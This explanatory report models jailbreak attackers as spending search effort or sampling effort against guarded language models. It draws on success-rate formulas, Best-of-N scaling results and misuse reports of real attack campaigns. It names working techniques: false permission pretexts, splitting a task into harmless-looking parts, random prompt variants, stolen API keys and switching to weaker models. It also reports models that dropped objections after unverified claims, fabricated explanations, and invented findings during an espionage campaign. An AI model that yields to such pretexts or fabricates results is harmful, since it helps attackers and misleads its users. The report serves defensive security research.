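# Search Effort and Sampling Effort in Models of Attackers on Language Models

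## Two ways to spend effort against a guarded model

A large language model is a program that answers a text input, called a prompt. Companies that offer these models to the public add safeguards so that the models will help with homework and software but not with chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Someone who wants that help can put effort into finding a better prompt or into trying a prompt more times. A safeguard that makes good prompts hard to find may do little against someone who tries a mediocre prompt many times, and a tester who sends each request only once cannot tell how much repeated tries would achieve.

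### Why a refusal settles little

A model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the text and changes the odds for the next draw, so small differences at the start grow. The same prompt can lead to an apology on Monday and a page of instructions on Tuesday. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

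P(Y | q) = P(y₁ | q) × P(y₂ | q, y₁) × P(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

Here q is the prompt and Y is the answer, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on. The prompt fixes a distribution over possible answers. An attempt is one input sent to the model and one answer received, and that answer is a single draw from the distribution.

Refusal training changes that distribution by teaching the model to decline harmful requests. This moves probability from harmful answers to refusals, though rarely all of it. Output monitoring leaves the distribution unchanged and uses a separate system to block or flag harmful answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a mixture of the two. The company trained Claude Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, and it also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check both requests and answers during a conversation. It sets these classifiers to block many requests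 that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones.

An attack succeeds only if both layers fail in the same attempt. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the monitor misses one in 20 of those answers. Then one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

Developers cannot easily push that figure to zero. A safeguard trained on examples learns only an approximate line between allowed and forbidden requests, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that this line stays exploitable even though good defences can make it hard to cross. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary from July 2026, cites a stronger result: a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every possible prompt. Such a proof does not establish how much effort an attacker needs to find a prompt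 that works.

Quite direct evidence shows that a single refusal is weak reassurance. Beyer and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests from a standard test set to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, without using a jailbreak. The model answered 46% of the requests harmfully at least once within 50 attempts per request, and 65% within 1,000 attempts.

Testing with one attempt per request can rank models in the wrong order. After an automatic method had searched for a prompt for each request, one attempt got a harmful answer from Google's Gemma 3 1B on 20% of requests and from Llama 3.1 8B on 37%, which made Gemma look safer. With 50 attempts, the figures were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

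### Search and sampling

Search effort is money, computing or human time spent making the next prompt more likely to succeed than the last. Examples include a person who guesses what triggered a refusal and rewrites the request, and a program that scores thousands of candidate prompts and keeps the best. Sampling effort is spent making attempts without learning from earlier ones.

Sampling takes two forms. An attacker can send one prompt many times and collect many answers, relying on randomness in how the model generates them. Or the attacker can make many random variants of the prompt and take one answer from each, as in the Best-of-N method, which Beyer and colleagues describe as generating about 10,000 variants of a request. This is still sampling because the attacker doesn't use the result of one variant to choose the next.

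Trying new prompt variants and repeating a single prompt can give very different results. Suppose one variant in ten succeeds 1% of the time and the other nine never succeed, so the average success rate is 0.1%. An attacker who tries 1,000 fresh variants once each has about a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who picks one variant at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance, because repetition only resamples the model's randomness, which doesn't help with the nine in ten variants that never succeed.

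It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Beyer and colleagues compared taking all the answers from one final prompt with spreading them over the successive prompts from a search, and found only small differences at equal budgets. But those prompts all came from the same search and probably resembled one another more than independent random variants would.

Whether a method is search or sampling also depends on its results, whatever its designer intended. When the same researchers tested the prompts from each stage of five automatic search methods, only one method consistently produced better prompts as it went on, and a second did so to a lesser extent. A method that makes a hundred revisions without improving the prompt has in effect taken a hundred samples, with much more effort than sampling requires.

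### The basic formula

Let p be the per-attempt success rate, the probability that one attempt yields the harmful answer sought. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

success = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

At p = 0.1%, a tester who makes a single attempt will see a failure 999 times out of 1,000. Yet 100 attempts succeed at least once 9.5% of the time, and 1,000 attempts succeed 63% of the time. Search raises p and sampling raises N:

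| Per-attempt success rate (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The same values recur along the diagonals because, while p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. Making a prompt ten times more likely to work therefore helps about as much as making ten times as many attempts, and the better choice for an attacker is whichever takes less effort. This symmetry breaks down when p is already large, since a prompt that works half the time can become at most twice as likely to work.

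Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on the firm's safety tests, gives recent values of p for leading models. In November 2026 it listed a 1.4% chance of a break within one attempt for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons requests. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7% on chemical weapons requests and 6.2% on biological weapons requests. By the formula, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 50 attempts at 1.4% and after about 12 at 5.7%.

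These attempt counts are illustrations more than forecasts. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests to break models, so much search effort has already gone into each attempt, and some attacks run over several turns of conversation. A stranger typing a plain request would have a much lower p. The percentages are also averages across requests, while the formula applies to one request at a time. Because some requests are harder than others, Llama's rate rose only from 46% at 50 attempts to 65% at 1,000, not to near certainty.

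### Deciding what counts as success

To measure p, we must first decide which answers count as successes. A judge, either a person or another model, reads each answer and rates it against a given standard. That standard can change p severalfold, and it also changes which kind of effort works better.

Under the loosest common standard, a single harmful answer counts as a success. Beyer and colleagues use a judge model that gives every answer a harm score from 0 to 1, and they count a request as broken if any answer to it scores above 0.5. The success rate, ASR@N, is the share of forbidden requests broken within N attempts. This standard suits a developer who wants to know whether the model ever produces harmful material. It favours sampling because additional answers can raise the highest harm score but never lower it.

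Sampling also requires someone to identify the most harmful answer. A researcher can use a judge model for this, but a hobbyist with 1,000 answers about an unfamiliar subject may be unable to tell the one correct answer from the plausible wrong ones. Estimates of sampling effort should therefore include the work of sorting the answers, which is greatest for the people who most need the model's help.

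A stricter standard requires a complete and correct answer. *JADES* (2025) proposes applying it with a system of several cooperating models that splits the harmful question into sub-questions, checks whether the answer addresses each, and combines the results into an overall score. An answer that sounds compliant but omits a step would then score lower than it might with a less strict judge.

Finer grading can raise the measured danger as well as lower it. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) ran 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A yes-or-no count gave a success rate of 22.6%, but a four-level scale that also registered partial leaks showed the models to be more vulnerable. An attacker who can piece fragments together can use the partial leaks that a yes-or-no count misses.

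There is evidence that search eventually stops helping attackers who need a complete answer. Beyer and colleagues found that an attacked model's answers fall roughly into refusals, compliant answers that are incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. Their most effective search method reduced the number of refusals but did not make the remaining answers more harmful.

An attempt succeeds with probability p = r × c, where r is the share of attempts that get past refusal and c is the share of those that are good enough. This kind of search raises r, which cannot exceed 1, so p cannot exceed c. If only 2% of unrefused answers are complete and correct, an attacker whose prompt is never refused still needs about 35 attempts for an even chance of getting one. In the experiments, the most efficient mix also moved further towards sampling as the level of harm sought increased.

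That result is limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A harm score also does not show that instructions would work. An expert who can recognize a good answer might raise c by asking better questions, which the automatic methods could not do.

The most demanding standard is a universal jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) uses the term for jailbreaks that consistently get through safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries. Search is especially useful under this standard because the attacker only has to do it once, while sampling must be repeated for every new request.

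Suppose that at p = 0.1% a request takes 1,000 attempts on average, and that a universal jailbreak takes as much effort to find as 10,000 attempts and then works half the time. For one question, sampling takes about a tenth of the effort of finding and using the jailbreak. For eleven or more questions, the jailbreak takes less effort than sampling. For 100 questions, it takes the equivalent of 10,200 attempts, while sampling takes 100,000.

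The case for search is stronger when a project has several steps. An attacker who needs answers to five separate requests, with a 63% chance on each, has about a 10% chance of getting all five.

The price of this kind of success varies widely between models. The nonprofit FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

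"Held" here means held against the effort FAR.AI made. Five days after those results came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers have lacked a common way to express these differences. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Fable 5. The next month, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for using powerful models for cyber defence. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical severity, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level,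 which they may raise but not lower.

Capability gain measures how much a successful jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been a serious concern. The same output today gains an attacker nothing, since every scanner detects Log4Shell. This axis concerns the value of success more than the effort behind it, with one exception. A jailbreak that yields many outputs of which only a few work scores lower, because the attacker needs the expertise to pick them out, as with sampling.

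Breadth of capability gain is the number of offensive tasks on which the same technique works. It therefore measures how many requests an attacker can spread the effort of a search across. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponization measures how easily an attacker who knows the technique can turn it into a running attack. Under a shorter definition that Anthropic had given in June, a jailbreak that needs "a great deal of skilled prompting and many retries" scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high. The retries are sampling effort, and the score rises with p. The skilled prompting is search effort that the attacker must repeat for each use.

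Discoverability, the axis that concerns search effort, is how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A public technique gets the full score, however hard it was to discover. Search effort differs from sampling effort because one person can do it for everybody. Once somebody posts a jailbreak that took a skilled team half a year to find, the next attacker can use it without any search, whereas each attacker who relies on retries has to make their own.

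The scale doesn't include a probability or a price, so readers can't infer p or N from a CJS level. Because the scale adds the axes together, the total also doesn't show how much each one contributed. The scale covers only cyber misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks, because each developer currently grades reports about its own models with its own, often unpublished, rubric.

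Resilient Cyber objects that this type of severity score ignores the setting, since the same jailbreak has different consequences in a customer service chatbot and in a model that controls production systems. The commentary draws on long experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which many organisations used as their main guide to what to fix first, with poor results. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had nonetheless proposed its own CVSS-style rating.

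Three of the four axes measure how broad, dependable and easy to pass on a technique is, so they favour the products of successful search. A lucky sample has none of those qualities, but Anthropic lets assessors raise the level in such cases, for example when a single output reveals a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

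## Describing attackers from misuse reports

A safeguard that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of defeating protects well against someone who gives up after ten attempts, but poorly against someone who can make ten thousand. Whether a safeguard is strong enough therefore depends on the attacker budget, meaning the money, computing power, accounts, hours of skilled work and calendar time the attacker has available. It also depends on how many different forbidden requests the attacker wants answered and whether the attacker can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

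The main evidence for such figures comes from misuse reports, which AI developers and security firms write to warn one another about criminals and spies. These reports mostly describe malware and stolen data, so a modeller has to search them for how long each attacker kept trying, how many accounts the attacker used, and what the attacker did after a refusal.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

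In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, described a large collection of prompt logs from attackers' computers. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save the user's prompts on the machine where they run. The researchers could read these logs because the attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

Talos found that attackers usually claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Some attackers said they owned the equipment, and others called the work a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Attackers also split risky work over several sessions and files so that each part looked harmless. One attacker put the claim of permission into the model's saved memory, where it applied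 to every later session without further argument.

One operator, who wanted to send test messages to a huge list of old email addresses, overcame a model's objection with very little search effort. The model objected that the recipients had never joined the service named in the messages. The operator replied that they were former members. The model reversed its view because of this one unverified claim, and made up an explanation for the data that contradicted it.

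Refusals did slow some attackers. A novice with little understanding of programming was building tools for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which knock a service offline by flooding it with traffic from many machines. The novice said at first that they were testing the protection of their home network, and after some discussion the model wrote the tools. It started to object later, when the novice asked for changes and the number of connected devices grew. The novice seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. From then on, they had to argue for each repair, repeatedly insisting that the devices were their own virtual machines.

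By that point the model had already supplied the basic functions, so the pushback came too late to prevent all of the harm. It still hindered this operator more than it would have hindered a programmer, who could have repaired the tools without help. A novice needs the model again whenever something breaks, and each new request is another chance for the model to refuse.

The skilled attackers in the logs had far less trouble. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that could take an attack from the first survey of a target to lasting access without human action. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents (programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks) and gave them 15 written playbooks. No single agent had a task that resembled a whole attack. The researchers found little or no sign of refusals, and the operators broke into a series of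 targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. They put their skill into the design, which they could reuse in every campaign over several months.

Skill at judging answers is separate from skill at programming. The bulk-mail operator left nearly all the coding to the model but knew the mail business well. When a report listed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, the operator saw that the figures were implausible and made the model look for the fault. The DDoS novice had no comparable knowledge.

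One Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the Telegram messaging service. They spent a lot of time trying to persuade a guarded model to help. After its refusals, they switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's agent then copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

Deliberate sampling is almost absent from these logs, although the models were inconsistent enough that it could have worked. In the 64 sessions of a Brazilian security tester, the model refused to run one exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In other conversations it went ahead with password attacks after a short claim of ownership. But Talos describes nobody who sent one prompt hundreds of times in the hope of a lucky answer. Axios mentions that some attackers opened new sessions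 midway through a task to get around restrictions, which is the closest behaviour to deliberate sampling. Such sampling was probably rare because a plain claim of permission worked so often that few attackers needed anything else.

### Stolen access, persistence and volume

Reports from the developers themselves fill in what the logs leave out, especially how long attackers last and how much they send.

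In a November 2025 article, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, describes a small case that is easy to model (Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*). An attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then posed as a participant in a security competition and got useful help. The search took only this one revision, and the attacker reused the same pretext for several weeks, for phishing and other attacks.

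Stolen access goes further and removes money as a limit. Programs reach a commercial model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer, and anyone who copies the key can run up that customer's bill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which used stolen keys. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from an AI vendor, then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. That attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not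 yet released, and all of them failed.

Some groups sell stolen access to AI services. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft announced that it was naming in court the main developers of tools to bypass the guardrails of AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service. The network combined stolen keys with custom software and resold the access, according to *Storm-2139* in Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups. Its output included intimate images of people who had not consented. The four people Microsoft named came from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025).

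In such a network, the developers do the searching and their customers only have to pay, so a customer may have no more skill than the DDoS novice. Anyone who estimates search effort from the skill of the person typing will therefore overestimate the protection.

Attackers who meet refusals or lose accounts often carry on. In Anthropic's cases, one person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts, and an Iranian malware developer used free accounts under 16 organisations. Claude refused nine in ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the developer broke the work into smaller pieces. A cell in Yemen writing guidance software for rockets also met many refusals and split its work over many sessions. People banned from one service can remain active on another. In a case from Kenya, OpenAI told Anthropic about a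 repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to someone using Claude to write batches of fake grassroots political posts.

State-linked groups have the skill for long technical searches, but the best-documented one also lied to the model about its identity and purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Their software then gave it small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. At its peak, the system sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second.

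People did little of this work themselves. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as login details that did not work. The state-sponsored group's operators therefore had to check every result carefully.

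Another espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations. Its agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it repeatedly until it was no longer detected. This is search in the strict sense, aimed at antivirus software instead of a language model. A group that can automate this loop could presumably build a similar one against a model's refusals if simpler methods stopped working.

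The largest volumes come from distillation, training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges in a campaign it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. When Anthropic banned one Alibaba pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

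Most of this volume is not sampling effort, because the attackers were not waiting for a rare success. A Chinese app studio ran fake dating profiles on Claude and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The thousands of requests in the Chinese espionage campaign likewise carried out the operation itself, after the cover story had succeeded. A modeller can use such figures to estimate how many attempts an attacker could make, but not how many the attacker needed.

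One distillation case comes close to illustrating the choice between search and sampling. An AI laboratory tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, the working that the model does before it answers, by sending over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the laboratory used those techniques in a larger campaign. The first batch was large-scale sampling, and selecting the techniques that worked made it search. If one technique in a thousand had worked, a test of that size would have found about twelve.

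### Three attackers

The table describes three kinds of attacker based on these cases. A hobbyist is one person with ordinary accounts and little specialist skill. An API abuser uses paid, stolen or resold access at high volume. A well-resourced group is a state service, a large company or an organised team with its own experts. "Evidence" means at least one documented case supports the entry, and "assumed" means the entry is a round number chosen for calculation.

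| | Hobbyist | API abuser | Well-resourced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $100 a month (assumed) | Little of their own, as the key's owner pays (evidence) | $1 million a year or more (assumed) |
| Accounts | 1 to 30 (evidence) | Tens to thousands, or other people's keys (evidence) | Thousands, with replacements ready (evidence) |
| Skilled hours | Under 10 in all (assumed) | About 100 a month (assumed) | 1,000 or more a month (assumed) |
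| Calendar time | Days to weeks (assumed) | Three weeks to a month on stolen keys (evidence) | Months (evidence) or years (assumed) |
| Ability to run own models | Small open models on a home computer (assumed) | Can send refused prompts to other models (evidence); can run open ones (assumed) | Runs its own (evidence) |
| Ability to tell a correct answer from a wrong one | Poor (evidence) | Good for code and logins, which software can test (evidence); poor elsewhere (assumed) | Good, through experts and field tests (evidence) |
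| Different forbidden requests | 1 to 10 (assumed) | Hundreds, across many customers (assumed) | Hundreds to thousands (assumed) |
| Attempts possible per day | Up to 100 (assumed) | Thousands to over 100,000 (evidence) | Up to 3 million (evidence) |

The upper figure of 30 accounts for a hobbyist comes from the operators in Bangladesh and Iran, who were more determined than a casual user, so it is closer to a ceiling than a typical value. For API abusers, the low end of the daily volume comes from a resale service that exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a matter of days, and the high end comes from the dating studio, which averaged about 170,000 a day. For the well-resourced group, the evidence on judging answers includes the cell in Yemen, which test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the cell returned to Claude to ask why. A physical test is a very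 good way to check an answer, but it is slow and expensive.

There is solid evidence that well-resourced groups run their own models. Anthropic found a Chinese defence researcher using a self-hosted model alongside Claude. A surveillance system built for Mali's intelligence service also ran entirely on local models, so banning the developer's Claude account did not affect the finished system. However, such groups don't always run their own models. Joyce reports that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware that got its commands from a language model hosted on Hugging Face, a public platform for open models.

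The entries for money and hours have the least support in the table. None of these reports gives an attacker's total spending on AI. The only direct evidence of a tight budget is slight, and comes from a novice bug hunter in the Talos logs who kept telling the model to use as few tokens as possible. Anyone using the assumed entries should check whether a conclusion still holds when those entries are ten times higher or lower.

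The columns describe budgets, and a person can move between them. The French-speaking activist worked alone, as a hobbyist would, but the stolen keys provided an API abuser's budget. Technical skill is a poor way to sort attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each from 0 to 100 for how concerning its use of AI was. The correlation between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The choice between chat, API and coding tool made no measurable difference to risk either. Four-fifths of the attackers had misused Claude Code, so a defender can't identify API abusers by looking for people who use a programmer's interface.

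### Options besides search and sampling

In a model with only search and sampling, the attacker keeps asking the same system for the same thing. Few of the attackers in these reports did that. A realistic model needs to give the attacker at least four other options.

An attacker's lowest-effort option is to reuse a known jailbreak, which works until the developer blocks it. The attacker Google described reused their own pretext, and Storm-2139's customers bought methods other people had developed. A model should represent this option with the probability that a working jailbreak is already available, its price, and its expected lifetime.

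Reframing the request is strictly a form of search, but it deserves a separate entry because it takes much less effort. An automatic search may need thousands of attempts, while a false claim of permission takes a minute to type. A modeller can assume that every attacker tries reframing first, with a small fixed effort and a substantial chance of success, and uses automatic search only if reframing fails.

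Splitting the task replaces one request that the model would probably refuse with several that it would probably accept. Suppose it accepts an openly malicious request one time in ten, but accepts each of five harmless-looking parts nine times in ten. It then accepts all five parts 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and the attacker can retry any part that fails. Splitting takes skilled time, because someone has to know how to divide the problem and put the answers back together. That is easier for the builders of a toolkit like Hephaestus than for the DDoS novice.

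The option of switching to a weaker or less guarded model limits all the others. The best-documented examples come from biology. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to American models. Its developers had added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator was back within days. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models available. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help.

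Attackers can also switch between leading models. The Chinese developer Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, explicitly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

An attacker who can switch models should pay extra for the guarded model only up to the value it adds over the best alternative. Suppose a good answer is worth $1,000 to the attacker if it comes from the guarded model and $900 if it comes from an uncensored one. The attacker should then spend at most $100 more on the guarded model than on the alternative, which buys 5,000 attempts at two cents each. If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, success takes 1,000 attempts on average and costs $20, so the attacker keeps using the guarded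 model. If better safeguards reduce p to 0.001%, the average cost rises to $2,000 and the attacker switches to the uncensored model.

The safeguard in this example stops the guarded model from helping, but the attacker still gets an answer worth $900 from an unguarded model. The benefit to the public depends on how much worse the unguarded model is, and it shrinks whenever someone releases a better one.

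A weaker model also gives more wrong answers, and hobbyists are the least able to spot them. They can easily switch to a weaker model but will find it hard to benefit unless they can run the answer and see whether it works.

### Who is missing from the reports

All of this evidence concerns attackers who were caught or careless. The Talos logs came from people who exposed their own files. More careful attackers might use more sophisticated methods, so the absence of such methods from the logs is weak evidence that nobody uses them.

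Misuse reports are also biased in the opposite direction, because someone who gave up after three refusals would have produced no malware, no victims and little for an investigator to write about. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because these had left enough detail to classify. The sample therefore probably includes few attackers whom refusal training stopped at once. Such reports make safeguards look weaker against casual users than they are, and may make the remaining attackers look less skilled than they are. Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

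Trends have the same problem. Guru and colleagues found that the share of attackers at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

A developer also sees only its own service. If an attacker stops using Claude, Anthropic often can't tell whether that person gave up, opened a new account or went to another company. None of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This could be because the safeguards are strong, because attackers prefer models that are easier to misuse, or because some attackers escape notice. Zhipu's retreat from Fable is direct evidence for the safeguards, but Anthropic, which reported it, also built them. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from a finding that companies can't rely on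 model guardrails. These interests don't make the cases false, but they affect which cases readers hear about.

The biggest gap for estimating p is that investigators seldom count attempts. They count what matters to an investigation, such as accounts, victims and commands. Talos reports more than 4,200 tool actions in two long sessions with a Chinese-speaking operator, but one accepted prompt can set off hundreds of actions, so there might have been far fewer attempts.

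The Iranian malware developer is a rare exception, since Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests. This refusal rate is an average over different requests, and an accepted request may not have produced a correct answer. The rate therefore cannot be read as p = 10%, which would give an even chance of success after about seven attempts. To get a usable p, an AI developer would have to report how often attackers repeated the same request and how each attempt ended. AI developers hold these records and could publish the counts without revealing any prompts.

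### Units of cost

Even a full count of attempts would leave the problem of comparing them with other kinds of effort. Researchers who design attacks report their efficiency in queries, running time or the length of the final prompt, and different papers use different combinations. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a single measure: the total number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The total covers every model that the attack uses, including any that write prompts or judge answers. For each model they estimate

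operations = 2 × tokens × parameters,

where tokens are those that the model reads and writes, and parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Methods that also need to work backwards through the model, to find out which changes to a prompt would help, pay twice as much again for that step.

One attack prompt in their paper took about 10¹⁴ operations to produce against Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The model uses about as many operations to process 7,000 tokens. When the researchers added a filter against unnatural text and adapted the attack to get past it, the prompt took about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 60 times as many. The number of operations does not depend on the hardware, so researchers can use it to measure how much harder a defence makes a search.

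Its weakness is that it leaves out work the attacker reuses. Boreiko and colleagues point out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a table counts as an attack of zero operations. To a lesser degree, the count also understates the work behind some well-known automatic attacks, including the one in the example above, because they start from templates that people wrote beforehand.

The researchers reply that ready-made templates have limited practical value because developers will probably block them in newer models. This is plausible for odd strings of characters, but the misuse reports suggest it is less likely for ordinary pretexts. In November 2025, Google described an attacker who posed as a competitor in a security contest, and the same pretext still worked in logs that Talos published in August 2026. This pretext is hard to block because real contestants and security testers say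 the same thing.

No single unit suits all attackers, as a batch of 10,000 attempts shows. Suppose each attempt uses 1,000 tokens:

- On an open model with 8 billion parameters, the batch takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 27 minutes on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second.
- On a commercial model at one cent per attempt, it costs $100.
- With a limit of 100 attempts per account per day, it takes 100 days on one account or one day on 100 accounts.
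- If a person spends 30 seconds reading each answer, it takes 83 hours.

The API abuser with a stolen key can ignore the $100 but has to finish before the owner notices the bill. The well-resourced group can have software or junior staff sort the answers and send only the promising ones to its experts. The hobbyist has one or two accounts and no reliable way to sort the answers, so the 83 hours of reading are a bigger obstacle than the $100.

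## Predicting success from repeated sampling

The surest way to learn what 10,000 attempts per request would achieve is to make them. For one common test set of 159 requests, that would cost $15,900 at one cent per attempt and produce 1.59 million answers to judge. A developer would also have to repeat the test for each new model and each change to the safeguards. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict ASR@N, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers at least once in N attempts, from a test with only about 100 attempts per request.

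### The Best-of-N experiments

Much of this work starts from data in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which tested the leading models of the time on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. For each request, a program made small random changes to the text, sent the result to the model and passed the answer to an automatic judge. It repeated this with new random changes until the judge flagged an answer or the program had made 10,000 attempts. People then checked every flagged answer.

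Within 10,000 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful information on 89% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78%. Claude did so on 0.6% of them when asked once with the text unchanged. The researchers counted any answer with relevant information, even an incomplete one, so the figures don't show how often an attacker would get full and correct instructions.

Within 500 attempts, the random changes succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as plain repetition did, depending on the model. The gap was much smaller for Beyer and colleagues, whose prompts all came from one search.

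Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted most of their results:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b).

Here a and b are constants for a given model and type of input. The formula is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR@N) by the same number, 10^b. When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so the formula describes how that share shrinks. The results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and a tester can extend that line to larger N.

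Such a curve climbs slowly. In the published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A line through those two points has a = 3.2 and b = 0.28. It predicts 88% after 100,000 attempts and 95% after about 3 million.

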